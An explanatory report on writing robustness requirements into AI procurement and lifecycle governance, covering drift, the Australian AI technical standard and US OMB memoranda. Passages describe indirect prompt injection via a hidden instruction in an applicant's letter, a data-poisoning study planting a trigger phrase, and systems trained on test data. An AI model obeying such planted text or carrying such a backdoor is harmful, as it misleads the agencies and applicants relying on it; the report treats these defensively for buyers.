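# Requiring Robust AI Systems: Procurement Standards and Governance from Data Collection to Retirement

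## What robustness means and where a buyer can require it

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep performing as required when inputs, conditions or attackers differ from what its makers and users expected. A speech recogniser is robust if it still transcribes callers on a bad line, and a fraud detector is robust if it still finds fraud after fraudsters change their methods. Robustness matters to buyers because the supplier has usually built the system on other people's data and tested it under conditions unlike the buyer's own. Hospitals, tax offices and other public bodies can require it in the specification, in tests before they pay, and while they run the system. How much each requirement achieves depends on how the buyer defines robustness and how early in the system's life the buyer gets involved.

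Official definitions of robustness are broad. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, defines it in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard for testing neural networks, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no supplier can honestly promise. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the wording "a variety of circumstances". A supplier could meet that definition without testing the circumstances that matter to a particular buyer.

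*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives buyers a useful distinction between what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and the changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). What must stay stable depends on which errors do harm. A filter that picks out videos safe for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves. The changes the system must withstand need a limit. In a purchase, that limit is the operating envelope, the written description of the inputs, users and conditions under which the system must meet its requirements.

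ISO's draft illustrates the boundary of the intended domain with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. The system should cope with background talk, a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file and rare loanwords, which all fall inside the domain. Austrian German falls outside it. A buyer can still test the recogniser on Austrian callers to learn how it will handle them, but the test does not make it a product for Austria.

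### Accuracy, reliability, security and safety

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the true values, and it is always measured on a particular dataset. A good result on one dataset may be poor evidence of robustness. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled eleven results from other hospitals, covering 922,754 patients, and got 0.65. The lowest hospital result was 0.54.

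A failure of robustness explains only part of that gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of outcome labels and the use of antibiotics as an input may also have contributed to it. A buyer who compares a supplier's figure with a local one should therefore first check that both measure the same thing.

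Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It depends heavily on how people use the system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights each kind of task by how often users bring it. With this weighting, a speech recogniser that fails every speaker of one dialect can still score 99 per cent if those speakers make up one caller in a hundred and it works for everyone else. A robustness requirement that names the dialect exposes the failure.

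Security concerns deliberate threats, including the theft of a model or its data, and it overlaps with robustness where an attacker tampers with inputs or training material. Safety concerns harm to life, health, property or the environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if it always shuts down harmlessly when it fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a system built for the wrong purpose may pursue that purpose steadily under all conditions. A contract that demands robustness therefore still needs separate terms on security and safety.

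### How robustness fails

The most common problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. This can happen even when each individual input is of a familiar kind. ISO gives the example of a speech system whose developers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers. If 80 per cent of the actual speakers are men, the system's overall performance can change.

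Drift is distribution shift, or a fall in performance, that develops over time in use. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. All four got worse. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for a system that predicts patient deterioration, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for an imaging system. Calibration, which is whether patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent fall ill about 20 per cent of the time, worsened earlier. In the two acute-care systems it worsened while the AUROC still looked healthy, so a hospital watching only the AUROC would have noticed late. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients. These are associations in four systems at one organisation, and drift is not inevitable.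 *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91 per cent of 128 model-dataset pairs, and warns against treating that figure as a forecast for any given product.

Corrupted inputs can look like drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If subscribers lose interest, their recorded activity falls. It also falls if a faulty database join fails to match listeners to their listening, even though their interest hasn't changed. A change in the population may call for retraining, whereas a broken join calls for repair. The cause also affects how accurately the model's performance can be estimated. A standard method that assumes the population has changed was off by 0.01 on the chosen performance score when behaviour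 had changed. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than assuming that nothing had happened (0.09). The buyer often runs the database and the supplier the model, so each has a reason to suspect the other's part, and the contract should specify who investigates.

Adversarial inputs are inputs made on purpose to cause a wrong or harmful output. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), cites altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Language models can be attacked with less effort. An applicant could hide a line of text in a letter telling the model to recommend approval, and an office assistant built on that model might obey it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever stop it completely. The NCSC's *Prompt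 injection is not SQL injection* explains that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions and only predicts the next fragment of text. Databases had a similar weakness, but programmers could fix it by forcing the software to treat user input as data. No equivalent fix exists for language models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the NCSC advises managing the remaining risk through design and operation, which may mean restricting what the system is used for. A clause demanding immunity to prompt injection would therefore be worth very little, and a buyer would do better with one that limits what the assistant can do after reading a hostile letter.

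Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although for the largest model these made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The experiment included no models above 13 billion parameters and its main attack was crude, so it does not establish how exposed larger commercial models are. A poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary evaluation can miss the attack, and an acceptance test (which a delivered system must pass before the buyer accepts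 it) is likely to miss it too.

Supplier updates are a different sort of hazard because they often improve the system. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. When Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. But the score threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that installed the new version and kept its old alert setting would have alerted staff at a rate it had not chosen.

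### From data collection to retirement, and where the purchase fits

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages a system goes through. ISO's draft has seven and includes data preparation in design. Buyers are better off counting data collection as a separate stage, because someone else has usually done it before they get involved. The stages are then planning, data collection, development, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. Each can introduce a fault that is discovered only later.

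The typical planning fault is an operating envelope that is vague or too narrow. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) attributes model failures in general to this fault, by analogy with aircraft software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. That seems too broad, since poisoned data can ruin a model with a good specification. But it does fit the Austrian caller, because nobody decided whether the system should serve him, and the omission becomes apparent when he calls.

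Data collection introduces gaps in coverage. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture classifier that was trained on younger patients and raised many more false alarms on older ones. During development, a model can also learn the wrong cues. Kopanitsa describes a pneumonia detector that learned features specific to particular hospitals. It did well in its developers' own tests, but then performed very differently from one hospital to the next. Testing can miss both problems if the test data are too similar to the training data, so ISO asks for test sets that are independent of the training sets. All six models in the radiology review did somewhat worse on outside data than on their developers' own. Six is a small sample, but a buyer should expect a model to perform worse on the buyer's data than the supplier reports.

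During deployment, engineers may convert a model to run on different hardware with coarser arithmetic, and the converted model can be less robust than the one that was tested. Conditions also change once the system is in operation. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* mentions new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory equipment as causes of failing predictions. Evidence of a failure can appear long after its cause. A lender, for example, may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after the lending decision. ISO recommends a final robustness assessment before a system is retired, because an organisation that skips it writes the specification for the replacement without knowing where the old system failed.

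The buyer first defines the need, then issues a solicitation, a public or private invitation to bid that contains the requirements. It evaluates the bids, awards the contract to a supplier, and puts the delivered system through acceptance. The last stage is contract management, which includes paying, monitoring, agreeing changes and eventually ending the arrangement. IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, from the standards arm of an engineers' association, follows much the same order but divides the process into problem definition, planning, solicitation, critical evaluation and contract execution. The buyer has the most leverage at the award, because the supplier can refuse later demands or charge for them.

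| Lifecycle stage | When it happens if the supplier builds to order | When it happens if the model is finished | What the buyer of a finished model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Defining the need | Supplier's planning is over; the buyer plans its own use | Write an operating envelope and compare it with the supplier's |
| Data collection | After award | Before solicitation | Ask for evidence |
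| Development | After award | Before solicitation | Ask for evidence |
| Testing | Before and during acceptance | Supplier's tests before solicitation; buyer's at evaluation and acceptance | Test on its own data |
| Deployment | Around acceptance | Around acceptance | Test the system as installed |
| Operation | Contract management | Contract management | Monitor, and control changes |
| Retirement | End of contract management | End of contract management | Require final records and an orderly exit |

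An organisation that commissions a new system can inspect the data as they come in and reject them. The buyer of a finished model can only ask how the data were collected and the model trained, demand documents that support the answer, and decline to buy if the documents are poor. Testing makes up for some of this lack of control, but not for the risk of a hidden trigger. A buyer does control a small part of the training when the supplier adjusts the model to the customer. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had the second sepsis model tuned on data from their own past patients before they switched it on. Their results still differed widely, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation.

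### Laws, standards, frameworks and clauses

Four kinds of document contain robustness requirements, and buyers who confuse them rely on duties that nobody owes them. A law binds the parties it names whether or not the buyer asks for robustness, and public authorities and courts enforce it. For example, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (the categories with the strictest product requirements) to achieve an appropriate level of robustness throughout the lifecycle. Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act sets no metrics or thresholds and leaves them to standards.

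A standard is an agreed technical document from a body such as ISO. It binds no one unless a law or a contract refers to it. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO's robustness draft, dated December 2025, carries a warning that it may change without notice, so a contract that relies on it should give the date of the version.

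Voluntary frameworks are looser still. They organise good practice, and the organisations that adopt them check their own compliance. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's guidance in this area is voluntary and not legally binding. Despite its title, the Australian Government's *AI technical standard* is in effect a rulebook for agencies. Its criteria are either "required" or "recommended", and it applies whether an agency builds a system or buys one. Internal or external oversight bodies review how fully agencies have implemented it. An agency that adopts the standard remains accountable when a contractor does the work.

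A contract clause binds the parties who signed it, and the buyer has to enforce it by refusing acceptance, withholding payment, claiming damages or terminating the contract. Patients or benefit claimants whom the system fails usually cannot enforce it. A clause can be as specific as the buyer likes, and it can make a voluntary standard or framework obligatory by requiring the supplier to follow it. However, the supplier that signs is often not the company that trained the model. The duty passes to the company that trained the model only if the contract contains a flow-down, a term obliging the main contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors.

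## Choosing a governance framework for the whole lifecycle

Contract clauses take effect at particular moments, such as acceptance or payment, and a robustness requirement can get lost between them. The people who defined the need move to other work, the testers never learn which users the planners worried about, and the operations team takes over a system without knowing its weak points. A governance framework can prevent this, but it needs a named owner, decision gates at which someone can stop the project, evidence that the decision-maker must see at each gate, and a record that goes to whoever does the next stage.

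For example, a benefits office might buy a speech recogniser for its telephone line. At planning, the owner writes an operating envelope that includes callers with strong regional accents. At the data gate, the owner asks how many recordings the supplier has of each accent and learns that it has plenty for five accents but few for a sixth. The project may still go ahead, but the owner records the shortage, so the testers collect extra calls from speakers with the sixth accent. The operations team receives their results and tracks the error rate for that accent separately. When the supplier updates the model two years later, the office knows which test to repeat first. Without the record, the testers would probably have sampled calls at random and included only a few from speakers with the sixth accent.

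### The Australian technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* is a detailed public example that Australian agencies can work from. It divides a system's life into a "discover" phase (design, data, training and evaluation), an "operate" phase (integration, deployment and monitoring) and a "retire" phase (decommissioning). The standard contains 42 statements of what agencies need to do and 148 criteria for doing it, grouped under these phases and a further category that applies throughout.

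Ninety of the criteria are "required" and 58 are "recommended", but agencies must satisfy the required ones only to meet the standard, which they are not obliged to do. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), the government's adviser on digital policy, released the document on 31 July 2025, it "encouraged" agencies to apply it. Its *Standard for accountability* is only slightly firmer, stating that the officials in charge of AI policy at each agency should consider "strongly encouraging" use of the document. Some required criteria reflect laws that bind agencies anyway. A buyer who wants the rest to be binding has to adopt them formally and write them into the contract.

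The required criteria are unevenly spread across the lifecycle. Evaluation has 15 required criteria and 4 recommended ones, monitoring has 14 and 4, and all 7 decommissioning criteria are required. The data stage has only 9 required criteria and 18 recommended ones, deployment has 3 and 8, and integration has no required criteria. These counts are a rough guide to where a buyer may need to add duties, since some criteria matter far more than others.

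#### Owner, gate and record

A separate government policy on responsible AI use makes the owner and the main gate compulsory. Each AI use within the policy's scope must have an accountable owner named in the agency's register. Agencies may split this role between business and technology staff, and may change who holds it during the system's lifecycle. This helps match skills to the work, but staff who share the role may each expect the other to act on a bad result. A buyer who splits the role should write down who can refuse deployment.

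The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to begin an assessment at the design stage, finish it before deployment, and carry out any risk treatments they have agreed. If the inherent risk is high, a designated board or senior executive must govern the use, and the agency must review it at least every 12 months. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to decide whether the policy covers existing systems they have not yet assessed, and to apply it to those it covers.

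Agencies must review the assessment again when the scope, usage or operation of the AI use changes materially. A supplier's update may change none of these. For example, Epic's second sepsis model did the same job as the first, but hospitals needed different alert settings. The policy is weaker on such updates. Agencies "should" monitor what vendors change and "could" use contracts to obtain information about updates. A buyer should make both firm requirements and treat a supplier update as a reason to review the assessment again.

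The register formally records each use's lifecycle stage, owner and risk ratings, and whether the agency has applied the technical standard fully, partially or not at all. Agencies send it to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The minimum fields don't include test results, so the register may list who is accountable for a speech recogniser without recording which accents it handles badly. That information has to come from the technical records. The standard requires agencies to make systems auditable from end to end and to track versions, so the next team has records to consult.

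#### Data and testing

At the data stage, agencies must define quality criteria, validate the data, and measure how well the dataset represents the population the system will serve. They must also keep training data separate from the data used for validation and testing. These duties address gaps in coverage, such as the fracture classifier's gap with older patients. However, the Digital Transformation Agency only recommends that agencies profile their data, fix the problems they find, and trace where the data came from, although an agency that cannot trace its data will struggle to investigate suspected poisoning.

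The standard has a statement on testing for safety, robustness and reliability. Agencies must measure response times and resource use under various loads. They must test what happens when inputs are wrong or harmful and when components fail, including through fault injection (causing faults on purpose). They must also run stress tests over an extended period, with unusual cases and extreme conditions. In a separate test, they must have a diverse group of end users try the system in realistic scenarios.

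The standard only recommends adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. An agency could therefore deploy a language model for public use without ever trying to manipulate it with hostile text, and still meet the standard. The standard also only recommends regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), even though it warns that the methods used for traditional software are insufficient for AI. It suggests running two versions of the system on the same historical data and checking whether accuracy or fairness has fallen. A buyer should require both kinds of testing for any system that faces attackers or receives updates.

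The standard also lets agencies set the pass mark. They must choose measures suited to the system, and the standard suggests some, including adversarial robustness and drift, but it requires no particular measure or score. This is reasonable in a document that covers both chatbots and fraud detectors, but a buyer can conclude little from the claim "tested in line with the standard" without knowing the measures, the scores and the test conditions.

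#### Deployment, monitoring and decommissioning

Agencies must carry out readiness checks before introducing a system, and must introduce it in phases, for example by sending it a share of the traffic first. The guidance on those checks includes finding out whether the model updates automatically and whether the agency can switch that off. The ability to return to the last stable version is only recommended. It should be required, because an agency that cannot reverse a bad update has to either keep running a faulty service or shut it down.

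Once the system is running, agencies must test it periodically and monitor performance and drift against measures they have defined in advance. They must also watch for unintended consequences, which can include checking whether some groups have stopped using the system, because people it serves badly may disappear from its data. Setting thresholds that trigger an alert is only recommended, so an agency could track a decline for months without having decided how far performance may fall before someone intervenes.

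When agencies decommission a system, they must assess the effects of shutting it down, tell those affected, keep compliance records, remove or repurpose the computing resources and complete the documentation. The guidance suggests, but does not require, a review of the system's performance over its life. Anyone copying these criteria into a contract should use the body of the standard, because the summary at the front misprints two of the seven.

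#### What changes when the agency buys the system

When an agency buys a system that an outside company largely builds and manages, the Digital Transformation Agency classes its standard's criteria on data, training, evaluation, integration and deployment as "conditional". The buying agency may need the supplier's agreement to meet them, or may have to rely on its own rigorous testing and monitoring. Only the criteria for design, monitoring, decommissioning and the whole lifecycle apply in full.

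Evaluation is the stage with the clearest robustness duties, but the buyer of a finished product may lack the access to perform them. The agency should therefore secure test access, supplier evidence and notice of changes before awarding the contract. The standard does not set out a purchasing process, unlike IEEE 3119, the engineers' procurement standard.

An agency that uses a pre-trained model as supplied can leave some criteria to the vendor. If the agency fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small dataset for a particular task), it becomes responsible for applying the standard. An office that fine-tunes a speech recogniser on its own calls should therefore budget for meeting the data and training criteria as well as for the tuning.

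### What the agentic addendum changes

AI agents are systems that plan tasks and act through software tools with little human supervision. If an agent misreads a letter, it may update a record or send a payment, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (2026), published on 4 June 2026, contains eight new statements and 25 criteria for such systems. It is best-practice guidance, which agencies using agents are "expected to apply" alongside the main standard.

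The clearest new gate is that agencies "must not progress beyond early design or experimental stages" until they have confirmed data quality, governance and security, and assessed them as fit for the agent's level of autonomy. The main standard imposes duties on data but does not explicitly stop projects that have not met them. Linking the requirement to autonomy is also sensible, because patchy address records may be tolerable for an agent that drafts letters for staff to check, but not for one that sends them itself.

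At the design stage, the Digital Transformation Agency requires guardrails and fail-safes. Agencies should give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, put checks on its inputs, tools and outputs, and plan for automatic rollback and a kill switch. Humans must also oversee the agent and be able to intervene before it takes irreversible or high-risk actions. These controls suit the hostile letter problem because an agent that can read applications but cannot approve them will do much less damage if it obeys a hidden instruction.

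The addendum also requires testing agents for robustness against unexpected inputs or scenarios. Its guidance covers whether agents stay within their constraints, how often they complete their tasks, and whether they pick the right tools and pass them accurate information. It lists testing under adversarial conditions as a method that agencies "can" use, which only partly closes the gap in the main standard. The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests letting agents evaluate their own output in a second round of reasoning. This may catch slips, but a model that has treated a hidden instruction as genuine may do so again on review, so a buyer should not count self-checking as a robustness test.

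Agencies must monitor agents continuously while they are in operation. The Digital Transformation Agency lists drift from the agent's goals, injection attacks and poisoned memory among the things to watch for. An agent that keeps information between sessions could store a false instruction and act on it later. Controls on what an agent may remember, and for how long, are recommended but not required. At decommissioning, agencies must remove the agent's memory and tools as well as the computing resources. The addendum adds no statement on deployment, so the main standard's recommendations on rollout and rollback still apply.

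### How other frameworks compare

The best-known alternative is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that organisations repeat throughout a system's life. This makes it a good source of questions about robustness, but it is a poor contract term on its own because a supplier can follow it while choosing its own measures and limits.

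NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). The online edition explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which is a robustness topic. NIST is also adding material on particular uses, including a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. As with ISO's draft, a buyer who cites any of these should name the version.

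ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An annex lists controls for areas such as data, testing, monitoring and suppliers, and an organisation may omit a control with justification. Independent auditors can certify the management system. ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, describes the engineering work in more detail. It adapts general lifecycle processes for systems and software and adds some specific to AI, including continuous validation, or repeated checks that a model still performs acceptably. Neither standard sets a minimum level of robustness for products.

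ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body, covers baseline security for AI from design to end of life. It directly requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. It focuses on security, so it helps less when a model's performance declines because its users have changed. Its status as a European standard does not alone make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

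The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, whose first part appeared in November 2024, is a directive to the ministry's own organisations. Defence teams must be able to show that AI systems are reliable, robust and secure, and named senior officers are responsible for AI. The directive has more force than the Australian standard because teams inside the ministry cannot decline to adopt it, but it applies to suppliers only through contracts.

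In the comparison below, a "duty" binds whoever has adopted the framework. "Process" means the organisation must have or follow a process but sets its own level of robustness.

| Framework | Design | Data | Testing | Deployment and operation | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Recommended, as one possible measure | Duty | Duty for stress and fault tests; adversarial and regression tests recommended | Duty to monitor drift; rollback recommended | Absent |
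| Agentic addendum | Duty | Duty | Duty for unexpected inputs | Duty to monitor agents | Absent |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Process | Process | Process | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Process | Process | Process | Process | Absent |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Duty | Duty to protect data | Duty to test security | Duty, for security | Absent |

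These frameworks do address retirement, although the last column could be read otherwise. Their retirement rules cover matters such as records, data and access. None requires a final robustness assessment, but ISO's robustness draft recommends one.

For a public body, the Australian standard is the best starting point of the group because its criteria are specific enough to copy and follow the order of the work. The buyer should turn the recommendations on adversarial testing, regression testing, alert thresholds and rollback into requirements. ETSI's standard can add detail on security, and the agentic addendum is worth applying to any system that can take actions. A small office buying a low-risk tool will not need all 148 criteria, but it would still need an owner, a test before payment and a record of the results.

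### Whether a certified process shows a robust product

A supplier may answer questions about robustness with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate shows that an auditor found that the supplier's management system met the standard, after reviewing its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and records and checking whether staff follow them. Certification does not involve testing whether the product's errors on the buyer's data stay within a limit. A supplier could discover that the speech recogniser it is selling to the benefits office fails a quarter of callers with one accent, record the risk, accept it, review the decision every year and keep its certificate.

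The certificate's scope may also be limited to part of the supplier's business. If the supplier built its product on another company's model, the certificate gives no direct assurance about how that company trained the model. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the team and the product on offer before relying on it at all.

A good reply to this criticism is that a test result describes one version of a system on one set of data, and both can change, as Kopanitsa's declining clinical systems and Epic's second sepsis model illustrate. Robustness after acceptance therefore depends on a process that no acceptance test can replace, in which someone notices the change, repeats the tests and has the authority to act on the results.

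The certificate is not evidence of performance, even though the reply is right about what buyers need after acceptance. A process preserves robustness only if it includes suitable tests with a pass mark, and under ISO/IEC 42001 the supplier decides what counts as good enough. A buyer can find out more by asking what the process has produced for this product, such as regression results for recent releases, performance figures from live use, and an example of a release that the supplier delayed because it failed a test. A supplier with a working process should have most of this available. If a supplier can offer only the certificate, it has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the buyer still has to find out whether the system works.

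The same caution applies to EN 18286, the quality management standard written for the EU's AI Act, and to an Australian register entry that reads "fully applied". An agency can qualify for that entry using measures and limits it chose itself. Anyone relying on the entry should ask for the test report behind it and check which version of the system the report describes.

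## Meeting United States federal purchasing rules

A US federal agency that buys AI works under several sets of rules written for different purposes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, tells agencies how to test and supervise the AI they use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies order from, has written terms for language models, and these terms mostly cover government data. Congress has added security rules for the military. Neither OMB nor GSA states how robust a system must be, so an agency that wants a threshold has to set its own.

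A federal buyer should settle five matters, in this order:

1. whether the planned use is "high-impact" under OMB memorandum M-25-21, which decides how much testing and monitoring the agency owes
2. which terms M-25-22, the companion memorandum on acquisition, requires in the solicitation and contract
3. whether the product is a large language model, which brings in the neutrality rules of M-26-04
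4. whether the contract contains GSA's clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, and in which version
5. whether the buyer is part of the Defense Department, which has further duties under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026

### High-impact AI and the minimum practices

Memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers both AI that agencies build and AI they buy. Its strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use remains high-impact even if a person approves each decision. In a benefits office, a language model that recommends whether to grant each application would almost certainly qualify, even if a caseworker signs every letter. A tool that sorts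 the office's mail by topic might not, because no decision about an application rests mainly on its output.

OMB also lists fifteen groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud against government services, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. The single category is simpler than the Biden administration's scheme, which separated "rights-impacting" from "safety-impacting" systems, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

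The agency must carry out seven minimum practices for every high-impact use. Three directly concern robustness: testing before deployment, a written impact assessment and continued monitoring. The other four are training for the staff who operate the system, human oversight, human review and appeals for people affected by decisions, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

#### Testing before deployment

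An agency's tests and plans for reducing risk must reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world. If the agency cannot see the source code, model or data, for instance because the supplier refuses access, it must still test by other means. OMB says the agency can, for example, query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier evaluation data and receive the results.

Querying the service gives an agency better evidence than a test run by the supplier, because the agency sees each output itself. If the supplier runs the test, the agency has to trust the supplier's account, and the supplier sees the questions. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained on the test data, since a system can learn a test and still do badly in use. An agency that has to hand over evaluation data should therefore keep some cases back.

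OMB lists outputs that are "not robust" and deliberate manipulation of inputs among the sources of AI risk, but the testing practice does not expressly require agencies to test for either. An agency could test the benefits assistant on a thousand honest applications, but never on a letter containing a hidden instruction, and still reasonably claim to have tested it before deployment. The Australian technical standard has the same gap. OMB also sets no error limit, sample size or list of conditions, so two agencies can comply fully and learn very different amounts about the same product.

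#### The impact assessment

The agency must finish the impact assessment before deployment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare the result with the agency's existing process. It must also summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the system and explain why the data suit the purpose. For a finished model, the supplier has to provide much of this information before the award.

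Someone inside the agency who had no part in development must review the assessment. A named person, who must receive the reviewer's comments, must sign to accept the risk. These requirements are close to the owner and gate that a good governance framework needs. The signature makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about a weak result, though an official can still knowingly accept one.

#### Monitoring, updates and stopping

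OMB requires agencies to design monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the data or the context of use. Those are the usual causes of drift. Agencies must test and have people review the system periodically "where feasible", and must act on what they find. They decide how often to test and review it, and how far its performance may fall.

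The assessment must also provide for reassessment after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update or a change of conditions that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. This is a better trigger for reassessing supplier updates than the one in Australian policy. An update like Epic's second sepsis model could well meet OMB's definition, because it would make the old test results misleading. Whether the agency learns of the update depends on the contract.

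If a high-impact system does not perform at "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed, and must stop permanently if it cannot properly reduce the risk. M-25-21 gives no more specific performance threshold, so an agency that has not defined "appropriate" in writing before deployment will probably have to argue about it during a failure.

The human practices limit the damage when a system fails. They can also reveal failures that do not show up in aggregate scores. For example, if applicants from one region win their appeals far more often than other applicants, the agency has a reason to test the system on applications from that region.

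#### Exceptions

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. They must now safely stop using any high-impact function that does not comply, unless an exception applies. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must renew it every year. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

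Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The exemption makes sense for a trial meant to produce test results. But an agency that keeps extending a pilot could run a system on real cases without the full practices, so the approval should include an end date.

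M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The memo binds only agencies, so a supplier that declines to help with testing breaks no OMB rule, though it would breach its contract if the agency had included that duty.

### Terms for the solicitation and contract

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, appeared on the same day in April 2025 and covers the purchase itself. It replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's acquisition memorandum, which now matters only for reading older contracts. Agencies must judge early whether a system is likely to host high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If an agency reaches that conclusion only after awarding the contract, it may be required to run tests that need access the contract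 doesn't provide.

The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after its publication, and to options to extend existing contracts that agencies exercise after that date. It directs agencies to secure terms that let them monitor and evaluate the product during the contract, and terms that support the minimum practices where a high-impact use is likely. Other required terms reduce dependence on one supplier and protect government data, including by barring the use of non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Reducing dependence indirectly helps robustness, because an agency that can move its data and work elsewhere can more credibly reject a bad update.

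In M-25-21, OMB also encourages agencies buying AI, where practicable, to document a product's known limits and the origin of its data, to test it in real-world conditions, and to consider contract terms on continuous improvement and performance monitoring. Contracting officers can skip these recommendations, but for any high-impact purchase the agency should treat them as requirements, because it will need most of that material for the impact assessment anyway.

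OMB's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. These products can still affect important decisions if staff use their AI features to summarise evidence. A buyer should check how staff will use those features before relying on the exclusion.

### Neutrality rules for language models

OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) explains that the order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favouring ideological positions. The memorandum directs agencies to write these principles into contracts for large language models and to obtain basic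 documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy, a model card (a short technical description) and a route for users to report bad outputs.

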